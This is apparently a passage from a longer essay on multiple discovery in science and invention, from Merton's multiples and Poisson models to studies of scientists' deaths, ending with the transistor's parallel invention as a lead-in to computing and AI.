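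In 1961 the American sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 multiples that he had studied with his colleague Elinor Barber. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and two had nine. Merton thought singletons, discoveries made by only one person, were the oddity, though most people had treated multiples as curiosities. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his claim that all scientific discoveries "are in principle multiples", even those that look like the work of one person. The historian John Hedley Brooke, writing in the London Review of Books, describes singletons on this view as "merely forestalled multiples", meaning that someone else was working towards the same discovery but heard the news first.

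There is good evidence that different scientists can make the same discovery independently. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard recalled dropping a line of research when he saw that others had begun to follow it. The chemist Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished, and others made them again after his death. Scientists also hurry to publish, which would make little sense if they thought nobody else could do the same work. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton points out that scientists, historians, lawyers and Marxists had independently arrived at the idea of multiple discovery itself over the previous century and a half.

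Still, Merton's thesis is almost impossible to refute. If a discovery has no known rival, he can say that a rival gave up before publishing or had not yet started. The cases of Hadamard and Cavendish show that some singletons were forestalled multiples, but not that all were.

Merton himself was more careful in 1963, writing that a discovery is inevitable only under "certain, still poorly identified, conditions", because historians know who solved a problem but rarely how many people tried and failed. If each researcher working on a problem has a 1 per cent chance of solving it within ten years, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent with 100 researchers but under 10 per cent with ten. Merton feared that funding agencies would cut "wasteful duplication" and so prevent discoveries that had looked inevitable.

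He also argued that a second discoverer still contributes something. Scientists often overlook a published result until someone else finds it again, so a second discovery makes the result more likely to be noticed. If so, a person who was not needed to make a discovery may still have been needed to get it into use.

### What a genius is worth

Merton thought his theory could reconcile the heroic view with its opposite. He defined a genius as someone whose discoveries other people would eventually have made, though it would have taken many of them. One great scientist is therefore "the functional equivalent of a considerable array of other scientists". His evidence was that the greatest scientists were involved in many multiples. The physicist Lord Kelvin took part in 30, according to Kelly.

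Sidney Hook asked how many run-of-the-mill scientists could do the work of an Einstein, and Merton's answer is a large but finite number. But each replacement has to turn up in the right field at about the right time. If each of 30 discoveries had an 80 per cent chance of a second discoverer within ten years, we should expect six to come more than ten years late. The chance that all 30 would come within ten years is about one in 800. Under Merton's compromise, a single scientist could therefore still change when many discoveries are made.

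### Two close races

The telephone is the standard example of a multiple, though the details are complicated. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell applied for a patent on a way to send speech by wire, and Elisha Gray filed papers for a similar device at the same office. Kelly writes that Gray arrived three hours before Bell, but Brian Potter writes in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) that Bell arrived a few hours before Gray. Gray filed a caveat, a notice that he was working on an invention, which entitled him to a warning if anybody else tried to patent it. Bell filed a full application, but he did not get the telephone to work until March.

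Several others were close to inventing the telephone. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, notes that Philipp Reis had built a transmitter in 1860 and that Thomas Edison was experimenting with varying the current, the central idea in Bell's patent. The lawsuits over the patent ended in a Supreme Court ruling that filled a volume of the court's reports. Bell won, but three of the seven justices thought that another man, Daniel Drawbaugh, had invented the telephone first.

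Someone else would probably have invented the telephone soon if Bell had not, but Gray's rival filing is much weaker evidence that a telephone industry would have followed. Gray did not press his claim at first, because his lawyer told him that the telephone was not worth serious attention. Western Union, the telegraph company that later bought Gray's rights, entered the telephone business after Bell had shown that telephones worked. Without Bell, somebody might have made a telephone by 1877 and done nothing with it.

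The aluminium process of 1886 is a cleaner case. Aluminium was expensive because chemists had no cheap way to separate it from oxygen. An electric current can separate them if the oxide is liquid, but pure aluminium oxide melts only above 2,000°C. Charles Martin Hall, a recent graduate in Ohio, found that the oxide dissolves in molten cryolite, a mineral that melts at about 1,000°C, and he obtained his first metal on 23 February. In France, Paul Héroult applied for a patent on the same process on 23 April. Neither knew of the other's work, so without Hall the process would have arrived about two months later. The method had recently become worth looking for because dynamos had made large currents cheap.

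Kelly's most striking example comes from the Second World War, when secrecy kept rival physicists from sharing their work. The historian Spencer Weart found that six teams, in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States, independently derived the four-factor formula, which is used to calculate whether a nuclear chain reaction will sustain itself. The teams wrote the formula in different ways and drew different conclusions from it. Four treated it only as theory, while two used it in their experiments, and one of them built a bomb.

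Kelly concludes that the general idea of an invention is inevitable once its supporting technologies exist, but its particular form is not. In his view, the electric light bulb was inevitable, but an oval bulb with a tungsten coil was not. This distinction is sensible, but the atomic bomb does not fit neatly on either side of it. Although the formula was derived six times, only one team produced the weapon. The repeated derivations did not determine which country had the bomb first, and that mattered far more than a detail of form.

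### Blindfolded apple pickers

If most possible discoveries had several discoverers, individuals would hardly matter. But chance alone can produce hundreds of multiples even when many discoveries have no second discoverer. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed this in his 1963 book *Little Science, Big Science*. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching up and grabbing an apple at random from a tree with 1,000 apples. Two or more people grab some of the apples, one person grabs others, and no one grabs the rest.

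The number of hands on each apple follows the Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when many people each have a small, independent chance of doing it. If the average number of discoverers is μ, the probability that a discovery has exactly k of them is

P(k) = e^(−μ)·μ^k/k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. In Price's example μ is 1. The table compares his model with Merton's cases.

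| Discoverers | Expected among 1,000 possible discoveries | Merton's cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | cannot be counted |
| One | 368 | not counted |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five | 3 | 6 |
| Six or more | 1 | 11 |

The model's total of 264 multiples equals Merton's only because 1,000 apples happen to give that number. The pattern to explain is how quickly the number of cases falls as the number of discoverers rises from two to five, and chance accounts for this well. It accounts for the largest multiples much less well, because they are far more common than chance would produce.

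In this model, 37 per cent of the apples, or available discoveries, go to nobody, 37 per cent to one person and 26 per cent to two or more. Of the 1,000 people, 368 have an apple to themselves, and without them those apples would have stayed on the tree. A discoverer therefore has a 37 per cent chance of having had no substitute. We should expect hundreds of multiples even if more than a third of discoverers were, for the time being, irreplaceable.

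Unpicked apples stay on the tree, so others can pick them later. If a second group of 1,000 people tries, the chance that an apple still has no substitute picker falls to 14 per cent, and after a third group it is 5 per cent. The model suggests that a missing inventor may well not be replaced promptly but probably will be eventually, so the main effect is delay. The length of the delay depends on how soon the next group arrives.

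The psychologist Dean Simonton fitted the same distribution to three lists, including a larger one of his own, and let the average vary.

| List | Multiples | Fitted average, μ | Chance that a discoverer had no substitute, e^(−μ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ogburn and Thomas | 148 | 1.2 | 30 per cent |
| Merton | 264 | 1.4 | 25 per cent |
| Simonton | 579 | 0.8 | 45 per cent |

Simonton's results do not establish Kelly's conclusion that who discovers what is essentially random and that inventors are close to interchangeable. Imagine a problem on which one brilliant researcher has a 50 per cent chance of success and 50 ordinary ones have 1 per cent each. The average number of discoverers is again 1, and 24 per cent of such problems end in multiples, almost the same as the 26 per cent in Price's orchard. Yet removing the brilliant researcher doubles the chance that nobody solves the problem, from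 30 to 61 per cent. We therefore can't tell from a count of multiples whether inventors are interchangeable.

The model's most important numbers, in the first two rows of Price's table, are also extrapolated from the other rows, because nobody can list the discoveries that no one made and the three lists leave out singletons. Simonton later ran six computer simulations with different assumptions, such as researchers learning of one another's failures. The simulations produced similar patterns of multiples but different estimates of how many discoveries nobody would make.

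Discoveries also differ in how many people are looking for them. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that independently displaced the same earlier work, meaning that later authors cited them in its place. They count such papers as multiples and think the results support Merton. However, they found more very large multiples than a Poisson distribution would give, as in the last row of the table. Their measure is also loose, since two papers can replace the same predecessor without making the same discovery.

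If some discoveries attract more discoverers than others, individual discoverers are not equally replaceable. Suppose that half of all possible discoveries attract an average of 1.8 discoverers and the other half only 0.2. The chance that nobody else would have made a given discoverer's discovery is 17 per cent in the popular half and 82 per cent in the neglected half. *The Angel is in the Big Picture*, a response to Lemley in the *Michigan Law Review*, similarly distinguishes inventions that many people could easily reach from those that only one person could reach, and with difficulty.

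### How common multiples are

Lists of multiples are selective because their compilers went looking for multiples. A list of 148 cases shows that independent discovery is possible, but working out how often it happens requires a count of all discoveries. For comparison, 148 is 2 per cent of the 7,198 events in the chronology that Jonathan Huebner used to measure innovation.

The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, collects studies that started from all the work in a field instead. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked scientists whether anyone had ever published their results before they did. Nearly two-thirds said yes, but only 1.2 per cent said it had already happened to their current project. If they were on average halfway through, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. The two answers are consistent because somebody who completes 40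 projects, each with a 2.5 per cent risk, has a 64 per cent chance of being beaten to publication at least once.

Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, deposit their results in a shared database before they publish, so a count from the database includes teams that came second. Hill and Stein found that more than one team independently made the same discovery for 2.9 per cent of proteins between 1999 and 2017. Painter and colleagues looked for new technical terms in articles on evolutionary medicine and found that 5.6 per cent were introduced by more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks this figure is too high because it includes authors who used their own new term in more than one paper.

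If a scientist abandons an idea and the chance that someone else publishes it stays at 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that it is still unpublished after 20 years is between 54 and 67 per cent. These figures describe most scientific papers, but most papers matter very little. Clancy finds that researchers crowd around the problems they expect to be important. The most popular group of related proteins, for example, attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. If an important idea has a 10 per cent chance of rediscovery each year, the chance that it is still missing after 20 years falls to 12 per cent.

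Potter avoided the problem of unimportant work by starting from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. He took about 190 from the years 1800 to 1970 and searched the history of each for independent efforts. He counted a description alone if it included a mechanism that could plausibly have worked, and a failed attempt if its approach was broadly right. He found some kind of parallel effort in 105 cases (55 per cent). In 72 cases (38 per cent), at least two efforts succeeded or came close. The rate of parallel efforts changed little over the period and was similar for electrical, chemical and mechanical inventions.

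Unlike the older lists, Potter's includes singletons, so it can be used to check Simonton's extrapolations. In the chance model, an average of about 0.9 discoverers makes 38 per cent of completed inventions multiples, and an average of about 1.4 makes it 55 per cent. Both averages are within or close to Simonton's range. They imply that even for the most celebrated inventions, which have the best-documented rivals, an inventor may have had no substitute 41 per cent of the time if only successes and near-successes count, or 24 per cent if serious attempts and workable descriptions count too.

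Clancy worries most about ideas whose importance nobody expected, since few people will be looking for them. Potter replies that his list contains such inventions, including electrical induction, and that the overall rate of simultaneous invention is high anyway. He admits that this is weak evidence, because he did not compare these inventions with those whose importance was expected.

A better test would be to let two groups of scientists work in isolation and compare the results. The First World War and the Cold War both came close to creating these conditions. In the First World War, scientists on opposite sides largely stopped reading one another's journals. Clancy describes research by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, who compared the titles of papers from the two sides and found that their topics grew less similar each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet and American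 mathematicians also specialised in different areas. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, and learned that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on such problems.

These separations are evidence against the view that the state of knowledge determines what people discover next. They fit Clancy's conclusion that the trunk of the tree of knowledge is robust, while its branches and twigs could have grown elsewhere. But neither side was completely cut off, and nobody has checked how many of the most important Soviet results had American counterparts.

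### The same invention?

Multiples appear far rarer in patent records than in the evidence above. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied first. When rivals claimed the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference. Clancy counts 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014, against 6.3 million successful applications, a rate of about 0.02 per cent. Potter's rate is nearly 2,000 times as high. Part of the difference is due to the famous inventions on his list, but much of it comes from how people define "the same" invention.

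Lemley and his critics disagreed about whether inventors are replaceable. Patent law is meant to reward inventions that other people in the field could not have made. Lemley argued that almost all important inventions had two or more independent inventors, so the law's usual justification fails. He examined 33 inventions, from the steam engine onwards. He wrote that Edison "did not invent the light bulb in any meaningful sense", because William Sawyer and Albon Man had already patented one and Edison only found a better filament.

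John Howells and Ron Katznelson criticized Lemley's argument in *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011), published on the website IPWatchdog. They pointed out that Sawyer and Man's lamps burned for only a few hours, while Edison's invention led to lamps that lasted a hundred times longer and made electric lighting profitable. The courts had also ruled the Sawyer and Man patent invalid. Lemley had described the Wright brothers as racing the aircraft builder Glenn Curtiss to powered flight. Howells and Katznelson replied that the Wrights applied for their patent in March 1903, and that Curtiss first had contact with the field in May 1906, when he tried to sell them motors.

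In *Lemley Responds* (2011), Lemley complained that Howells and Katznelson had examined only four of his 33 cases, omitting the telegraph and the telephone, and had ignored Joseph Swan, who developed a competing light bulb in England. They replied that a scientist whose first four experiments all failed to replicate could hardly ask readers to trust the other 29. They accused him of retreating from "simultaneous" invention to "sequential" improvement, which nobody disputes. They also objected that some of his evidence concerned discoveries, such as oxygen and evolution, rather than inventions.

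The critics are right about Curtiss, and right that a lamp that burns out in an evening can't replace one that lasts for weeks. But Swan's lamp would have been good enough for someone who wanted electric light in 1885. Swan and Edison both patented light bulbs in 1880, and after Swan sued Edison in England, they merged their businesses there. IPBiz's *More on the Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2016) notes that Lea Shaver, another legal scholar, sided with Lemley in this part of the dispute.

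Howells and Katznelson also treat the rarity of interferences as definitive evidence that simultaneous invention is rare, and this is their weakest argument. A patent has to describe something that differs from everything before it, so patent lawyers define inventions narrowly. Two lamps with different filaments may be separate inventions in law even if their users would see them as the same invention. Interference figures also miss rivals who never applied for a patent or who gave up when they heard about the invention. Conversely, the 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison whom Kelly mentions are an example of simultaneous invention only if "light bulb" includes lamps that had no practical use.

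Whether an inventor was replaceable depends on what the invention was needed for and whether the rival version would have served, so neither the narrow nor the broad definition is correct in general. Ione (1999), in *Multiple Discovery*, defines a multiple as the independent expression of a "similar" theory or invention, which leaves open whether one version could have replaced the other. A looser standard of similarity will always turn up more multiples.

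### Independent of whom?

A rival who copied the first inventor is no evidence of what would have happened without him. Thomas Hancock is sometimes credited alongside Charles Goodyear with the process that makes rubber durable, but he started work on it after getting a sample of Goodyear's rubber. Potter excluded such cases where he could, but it is often impossible to know what an inventor had heard. Even a rumour that something works, without any details, can help a great deal, because people who hear it have reason to believe their effort will not be wasted. The gap between the first and second success may therefore be shorter than the delay that the first inventor's absence would have caused, or longer if the runner-up slowed down after learning that someone else had succeeded.

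Even when two people worked independently, both may have depended on a third. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus's book on population. Their double discovery shows that either of them was replaceable, but not that Malthus was. Kelly thinks that other naturalists would have reached the idea without reading Malthus, and he may be right, but the double discovery isn't evidence for it. Similarly, Samuel Morse had several rivals for the telegraph, but he relied on the powerful electromagnets of the American physicist Joseph Henry. To show that the telegraph didn't depend on any one person, we would also have to find substitutes for Henry and for the people he relied on.

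The more inventions a technology requires, the more likely it is that at least one of them had no substitute inventor. Suppose a technology rests on ten earlier inventions, and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of a substitute inventor within a few years. The chance that at least one of the ten had none is then 65 per cent. A historian who examined any one of the inventors would probably find a substitute, even though there was probably at least one inventor whose absence would have delayed the technology.

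## Inventions that waited for one person, and studies of lost scientists

It is hard to identify an inventor who had no substitute, because people usually stop looking for a discovery once they hear about it, and nobody learns how long the next person would have taken. This is why Merton could treat every discovery made by only one person (a "singleton") as one that others would have made if they had not heard about it first (a "forestalled multiple"). The best evidence against him comes from discoveries whose news did not spread, so that other people still had the chance to make them.

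### Discoveries that few people heard about

Gregor Mendel, a friar in Brno, spent eight years crossing pea plants, and in 1866 he published the rules by which parents pass traits to their offspring. When he crossed round-seeded plants with wrinkled-seeded ones, all the offspring had round seeds, but wrinkled seeds reappeared in about a quarter of the next generation. Mendel reasoned that each plant has two copies of a hereditary factor and passes on one at random. If both parents have one "wrinkled" copy, the chance that a seed gets two is ½ × ½, or a quarter. The work took a garden, patience and simple arithmetic, so a plant breeder could have done it centuries earlier. Biologists largely ignored it until 1900, when the botanists Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns published similar results.

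Mendel's absence would have changed very little, even though nobody caught up with him for 34 years. The delay his absence would have caused depends on when people began to use his idea, which was in 1900, when they could have had it without him. Historians dispute how well de Vries and Correns understood their own results before they read Mendel's paper, so a delay of up to about five years is plausible. Alan Turing's portable device for enciphering speech, which he designed in 1944, had no equivalent for more than a decade, but it had even less effect than Mendel's paper because the British government kept it secret and never used it.

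In the 1670s Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, a draper in Delft, ground tiny single lenses that were good enough to show bacteria. He published his observations but kept his best methods to himself. Robert Hooke saw the "little animals" in London in 1677, but only after reading Leeuwenhoek's description of them, and other makers took decades to match Leeuwenhoek's lenses. Without Leeuwenhoek, somebody might have noticed bacteria a generation later, or only in the 1830s, when compound microscopes improved. Even the longer delay would probably have made little difference to medicine, since doctors did not accept that bacteria cause disease until the second half of the nineteenth century.

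The longest wait on record was for the idea that the Earth is a sphere. Greek philosophers had worked this out by the fourth century BC. Part of Aristotle's evidence was that the Earth's shadow on the Moon during an eclipse is always round. Chinese astronomers recorded eclipses for many centuries, but they generally took the Earth to be flat until Jesuit missionaries brought the Greek idea around 1600. There is no clear case of anyone reaching it independently of the Greeks. The Chinese case shows that a large and learned civilisation can go without an idea for two thousand years after another has found it, though not that the idea depended on one person, since several Greeks discussed it.

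### Shannon and Einstein

Other scientists took up Claude Shannon's information theory and Albert Einstein's general relativity almost at once, so we can't observe when someone else would have developed them. We can only judge how close rivals had come.

Shannon's problem was noise. Suppose a channel corrupts 1 per cent of the binary digits that pass through it. If the sender transmits each digit three times and the receiver takes a majority vote, errors fall to 0.03 per cent, but the message takes three times as long. Engineers assumed that they could make errors rarer still only by sending more and more slowly. Shannon proved in 1948 that every channel has a capacity, C, and that at any speed below it, suitable codes can make errors as rare as the sender likes. For a channel with bandwidth W, signal power S and noise power N (of the common random kind), the capacity in bits per second is

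C = W·log₂(1 + S/N)

A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as powerful as the noise can carry about 30,000 bits a second.

Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley had worked on measuring the flow of information in the 1920s, but without a theory of noise. Around 1948, Norbert Wiener, William Tuller and others arrived at formulas much like Shannon's. None of them proved the surprising part, that nearly error-free communication was possible right up to the limit the formula gives. Several people therefore found the formula independently, but as far as anyone knows, only Shannon found the theorem. Without him, several people would probably have worked out the contents of his paper in pieces. Digital communication grew quickly in the 1950s and attracted many mathematicians, so a delay of five to fifteen years seems a reasonable guess.

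Einstein thought that his special theory of relativity had been ripe for discovery in 1905, since Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had most of the mathematics. His general theory, which explains gravity, is a better candidate for a singleton. In 1907 he realised that a person in free fall feels no weight, and took this as a clue that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann proposed that gravity is a curvature of space and time. He completed the equations in November 1915, within days of the mathematician David Hilbert, who had started from Einstein's ideas after hearing him lecture that summer. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had a different theory of gravity, but it gave the wrong answer for the orbit of Mercury.

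Some physicists have guessed that without Einstein, general relativity would not have appeared until the 1970s. That is possible but probably too late. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Newton's theory did not quite fit Mercury's orbit, so they had a reason to look for a better one. By the early 1960s physicists had also found another route to Einstein's equations, by treating gravity as a force carried by particles, although it helped that they already knew the equations. An estimated delay of 20 to 50 years seems defensible.

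The delay to technology would have been much shorter. Satellite navigation is the usual example of a practical use for relativity. Satellite clocks gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground, which would add errors of about 11 kilometres a day if uncorrected. Engineers who had never heard of relativity would have noticed the drift soon after launch and adjusted the clocks without knowing the cause.

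### Why the bicycle took so long

Some inventions arrive long after people could have made them. In 1817 the German inventor Karl Drais built a wooden machine with two wheels in line, which the rider pushed along with his feet. A medieval wheelwright could have built one. Pedals became common only in the 1860s, although people had been turning grindstones with cranks for many centuries. John Kemp Starley's Rover of 1885, essentially the modern bicycle, had two wheels of similar size and a chain driving the rear one. By then passenger trains had been running for 60 years, and Leonardo da Vinci had sketched drive chains about four centuries earlier.

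One explanation for the bicycle's late arrival is that the necessary parts were not available earlier. People had drawn chains, but factories could not make them cheaply and accurately until the nineteenth century, which also produced light steel tubes and good ball bearings. This explains the last step, to the chain-driven Rover, well. Hans Renold patented his roller chain in 1880, Starley's Rover followed five years later, and other makers were already trying chain drives, so someone else would probably have built a similar bicycle without Starley.

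A lack of parts does not explain the wait before Drais, whose machine needed no new ones. Bad roads and competition from horses may have discouraged people, but the idea was also strange. Earlier inventors of carriages driven by muscle power gave them three or four wheels, and hardly anyone seems to have suspected that a rider could balance on two. If the strangeness of the idea was the obstacle, one person could have brought the bicycle forward by generations, much as Laennec did the stethoscope with a roll of paper. Lack of demand is the most convincing explanation for the decades between Drais's machine and the pedal. The machine was a brief craze among people with money and leisure, and several towns banned it from their pavements.

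Ogburn claimed that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist, but it can still take decades to appear. These delays add up when one invention depends on another. If a technology takes ten steps in a fixed order and each comes ten years after it becomes possible, the technology arrives a century late, and nobody has an earlier date to compare it with. Exceptional people may therefore be able to save a good deal of time.

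### When a star scientist dies

Such estimates depend on guesses about what rivals would have done. Economists have looked for firmer evidence by studying what happens when scientists die while their colleagues expect to keep working with them.

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) started with 10,349 elite life scientists in the United States, about 5 per cent of the profession, and identified 112 who had died suddenly while still active in research, at an average age of 57. They matched the dead scientists' co-authors with similar researchers whose elite co-authors were still alive, and compared how each group's output changed. For example, if output fell by 10 per cent among the bereaved co-authors and by 4 per cent among the others, they would attribute a drop of about 6 per cent to the death.

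Across 5,267 pairs of stars and co-authors, the co-authors published 5 to 8 per cent fewer papers, adjusted for journal quality, after the star died. The decline took three or four years to become clear, and output did not recover. It was 12 per cent for co-authors who worked on the topics most similar to the star's. The decline was no larger for co-authors at the star's institution, or for those whose star had connections with the committees that award grants. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that losing the star's ideas hurt the co-authors more than losing the star's favours.

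Each star had 47 co-authors on average. If the co-authors were equally productive, a loss of 5 to 8 per cent of each one's output equals losing the whole output of two to four of them, in addition to the star's own work. Merton's estimate that a great scientist is worth a considerable array of others looks about right on this measure.

Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, applied a similar method to 63 eminent life scientists and 9,263 pairs of researchers. They measured how close two researchers' expertise was by comparing the journals they published in. High-quality output declined significantly only for the eminent scientist's closest intellectual partners. The number of papers fell more for partners with very similar or very different expertise than for those in between.

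A field as a whole may not suffer when a dead scientist's collaborators publish less, because other people may take over. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this with 452 star scientists who died while active, whether suddenly or after an illness. They used software that groups papers by topic to define 3,076 narrow subfields in which these stars worked, and compared them with 31,142 subfields whose stars survived. Papers by the dead scientists' collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent, but papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Collaborators had written only about a ninth of the papers, so the total rose by about 5 per cent, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

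Much of the increase came from researchers who had worked in other fields. They wrote about the subfield's central topics but drew on different earlier work. Their contribution was far larger among the most influential papers than among the rest.

| Long-run citations, compared with all papers of the same year | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3 per cent |
| Second quarter | +1 per cent |
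| Third quarter | +3 per cent |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13 per cent |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26 per cent |
| Top 1 per cent | +38 per cent |

The stars had rarely controlled grants or journals directly. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure who was still alive. Within a few years of a star's death, the field was producing as much as before but was moving in a different direction, because nobody had replaced the star's influence on what it studied. Some lines of work even seem to have advanced sooner without the star, so the counterfactual delay from losing a scientist can be negative.

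According to Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019), Azoulay thinks the newcomers' work was probably "normal science" rather than a revolution. The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn used "normal science" to mean work within an accepted framework, and "revolutions" to mean the rare upheavals in which a science adopts a new one. Dean Simonton, whose chance model of multiples treats discoverers as interchangeable, found it significant that even normal science depends on individual stars.

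### Inventors and their partners

Inventors in companies are closer to Kurzweil's subject than academic biologists are. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) used American patents and tax records from 1996 to 2012 to follow 14,150 people who had shared a patent with one of 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. Eight years after the death, the survivors earned 4 per cent less than a comparison group, and their patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, was 15 per cent lower.

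Most of the inventors who died were ordinary, so the result doesn't measure the effect of losing a genius. The effect was greatest for pairs who had worked together intensively, and most of the missing patents were ones the pair would have produced together. The deaths did not have this effect on co-workers who had never invented anything with the deceased. Jaravel and colleagues infer that partners gradually learn how to work with each other and cannot quickly develop the same understanding with someone new. An inventor can therefore be very hard for a partner to replace even if a rival team would have made the same inventions.

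German data suggest that employers can fill many of these gaps. *Filling the Gap* (Poege, Gaessler and colleagues, 2026) studied 845 unexpected deaths among inventors in Germany and about 3,500 people who had patented with them. When the inventor who died had worked for a different organisation, the co-inventor's patents fell by 8 per cent, or 14 per cent after adjusting for quality. When both had worked for the same organisation, the average effect was almost zero. Firms that recorded their employees' knowledge well and were good at hiring made up for the loss, while firms that did neither well saw a sizeable fall. But losing one of a firm's own top performers did significant harm.

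This supports Randy Isaac's explanation of Moore's law, in which firms look for substitutes because they have a target to meet. It also suggests that replacement is not automatic, since it happened where an employer had a reason and the means to arrange it, and nobody was responsible for replacing Drais or Mendel.

### The scientists whom Germany dismissed

In 1933 the Nazi government began to dismiss Jewish scientists and political opponents from the universities. The economist Fabian Waldinger used these dismissals to study what happens when a department loses many people at once. For *Peer effects in science* (2011), he collected data on physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all German universities from 1925 to 1938. He found no evidence that those who stayed became less productive, even when the colleagues they lost were very good.

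In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) measured the output of whole departments and got a different result. He compared the dismissals with the bombing of university buildings during the Second World War. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much output usually varies), and output stayed lower in the long run. Losing 10 per cent of its buildings lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect wore off. According to a summary published by LSE, losing star scientists was particularly damaging, with the caveat that research now relies much more on expensive equipment.

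The two results are compatible. The remaining scientists worked as well as before, but their departments lost the work the dismissed scientists would have done there, and the universities failed to replace them. The loss to the world was smaller, since many of them continued their work abroad. Hans Bethe, who lost his post at Tübingen in 1933, later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. The dismissals probably affected which country had the best physicists more than how much physics was done worldwide.

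### Too late to test a founder

None of these studies can establish whether a major invention would have failed to appear without its inventor. The stars in *Superstar Extinction* had already published an average of about 139 papers each before they died. If Shannon had died in 1950, his colleagues might have become 5 to 8 per cent less productive, but information theory would still have existed because he published it in 1948. His death in 1947 would have tested whether the theory depended on him, but nobody would have known that a theory was missing.

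A missing theory would not show up in the comparisons. If nobody had discovered the structure of DNA, biologists in both groups would have done worse, and the difference between the groups might have been close to zero. Founders are also rare. If one star in a thousand would have gone on to found a new field, a sample of 112 has about an 11 per cent chance of including at least one. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. To measure everything a star contributes, they would need to know what the field gained while the star was alive, and they "can think of no experiment, natural or otherwise" that would reveal it.

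### Founding a field and extending it

One can therefore accept that most researchers are replaceable and still think that a few are not. On this view, progress depends on a small number of compact ideas, such as natural selection or Shannon's theorem, which only a few people are in a position to find. Once such an idea exists, many people can work out its consequences in parallel, and the absence of any one of them matters little. Kuhn called such a founding framework a paradigm. Kurzweil uses the word more narrowly, for a single method such as shrinking transistors.

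The chance model of multiples gives this view some support. Under that model, discoverers in neglected areas are the least likely to have had a substitute, and few people are likely to be working on a question that most of their colleagues have not yet thought of. But Chollet's simulation illustrates why the size of an achievement is poor evidence that its author was necessary.

In a later essay, Chollet suggested that one scientist's thinking may matter little more to civilisation than one transistor matters to a chip. The entrepreneur Flo Crivello disagrees in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, arguing that civilisation moves as fast as its fastest member, because one person who pushes the frontier forward does so for everybody. He asks why, if circumstances were what mattered, a patent clerk discovered special relativity when so many professors had more time and better company.

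This is a good argument that ability matters, but the length of the delay depends on how far the fastest person is ahead of the second fastest. Crivello's own examples suggest that the gap is often short. He names Columbus, but Pedro Álvares Cabral reached Brazil while sailing for India in 1500, eight years after Columbus's first voyage. He also names Darwin, but Wallace reached the same theory independently before Darwin had published it. Einstein's general theory of relativity supports his case better.

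Practical progress does not always require a founding theory, either. Steelmakers learned to produce good steel in large quantities before chemists and physicists could explain most of what happened in the furnace. Where people can make progress by trial and error, the absence of a theorist may delay only the explanation of how a product works.

A theory's effects may have to wait for other advances. Shannon proved that good codes exist but did not show how to build practical ones. Robert Gallager described a suitable family of codes in the early 1960s, but they needed too much computation for the machines of the time, and most engineers forgot them. In 1993 a group in France presented different codes that came close to Shannon's limit, and other researchers soon rediscovered Gallager's. If Shannon's theorem had come ten years later, such codes might still have come into use in the 1990s,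 when chips were fast enough to run them.

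## Who was needed for modern computing and AI

A machine that outthinks people would rest on decades of earlier inventions. If only one person could have made any one of those inventions, the machine's arrival could depend on that person. For most of the inventions behind today's AI, someone else was at most a year or two from inventing the same thing. The transistor is one of the best-documented cases.

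### The transistor and the chip

A transistor uses a weak electrical signal to control a stronger one, so it can work as an amplifier or a switch. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain built the first working one in December 1947 at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly. Bell Labs kept it secret until 30 June 1948. By then two German physicists, Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, had an almost identical device in a house outside Paris. According to *How Europe Missed the Transistor* (Riordan, 2005), Mataré got consistent amplification from it in June 1948, six months after Bell Labs but before he could have heard the news.

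Both teams needed very pure germanium, which physicists had learned to make during the war for radar receivers. The idea of a solid amplifier was much older. Julius Lilienfeld had patented one in the 1920s, and Oskar Heil another in the 1930s. The Register's *The Transistor's Real Inventor?* (2007) mentions a claim that William Shockley, who led the Bell Labs group, built a working version of Lilienfeld's design, though Shockley never cited either man in his papers. In the spring of 1945 Shockley and Welker separately tested similar designs, and both failed. Bardeen's explanation of Shockley's failure led to a working transistor.

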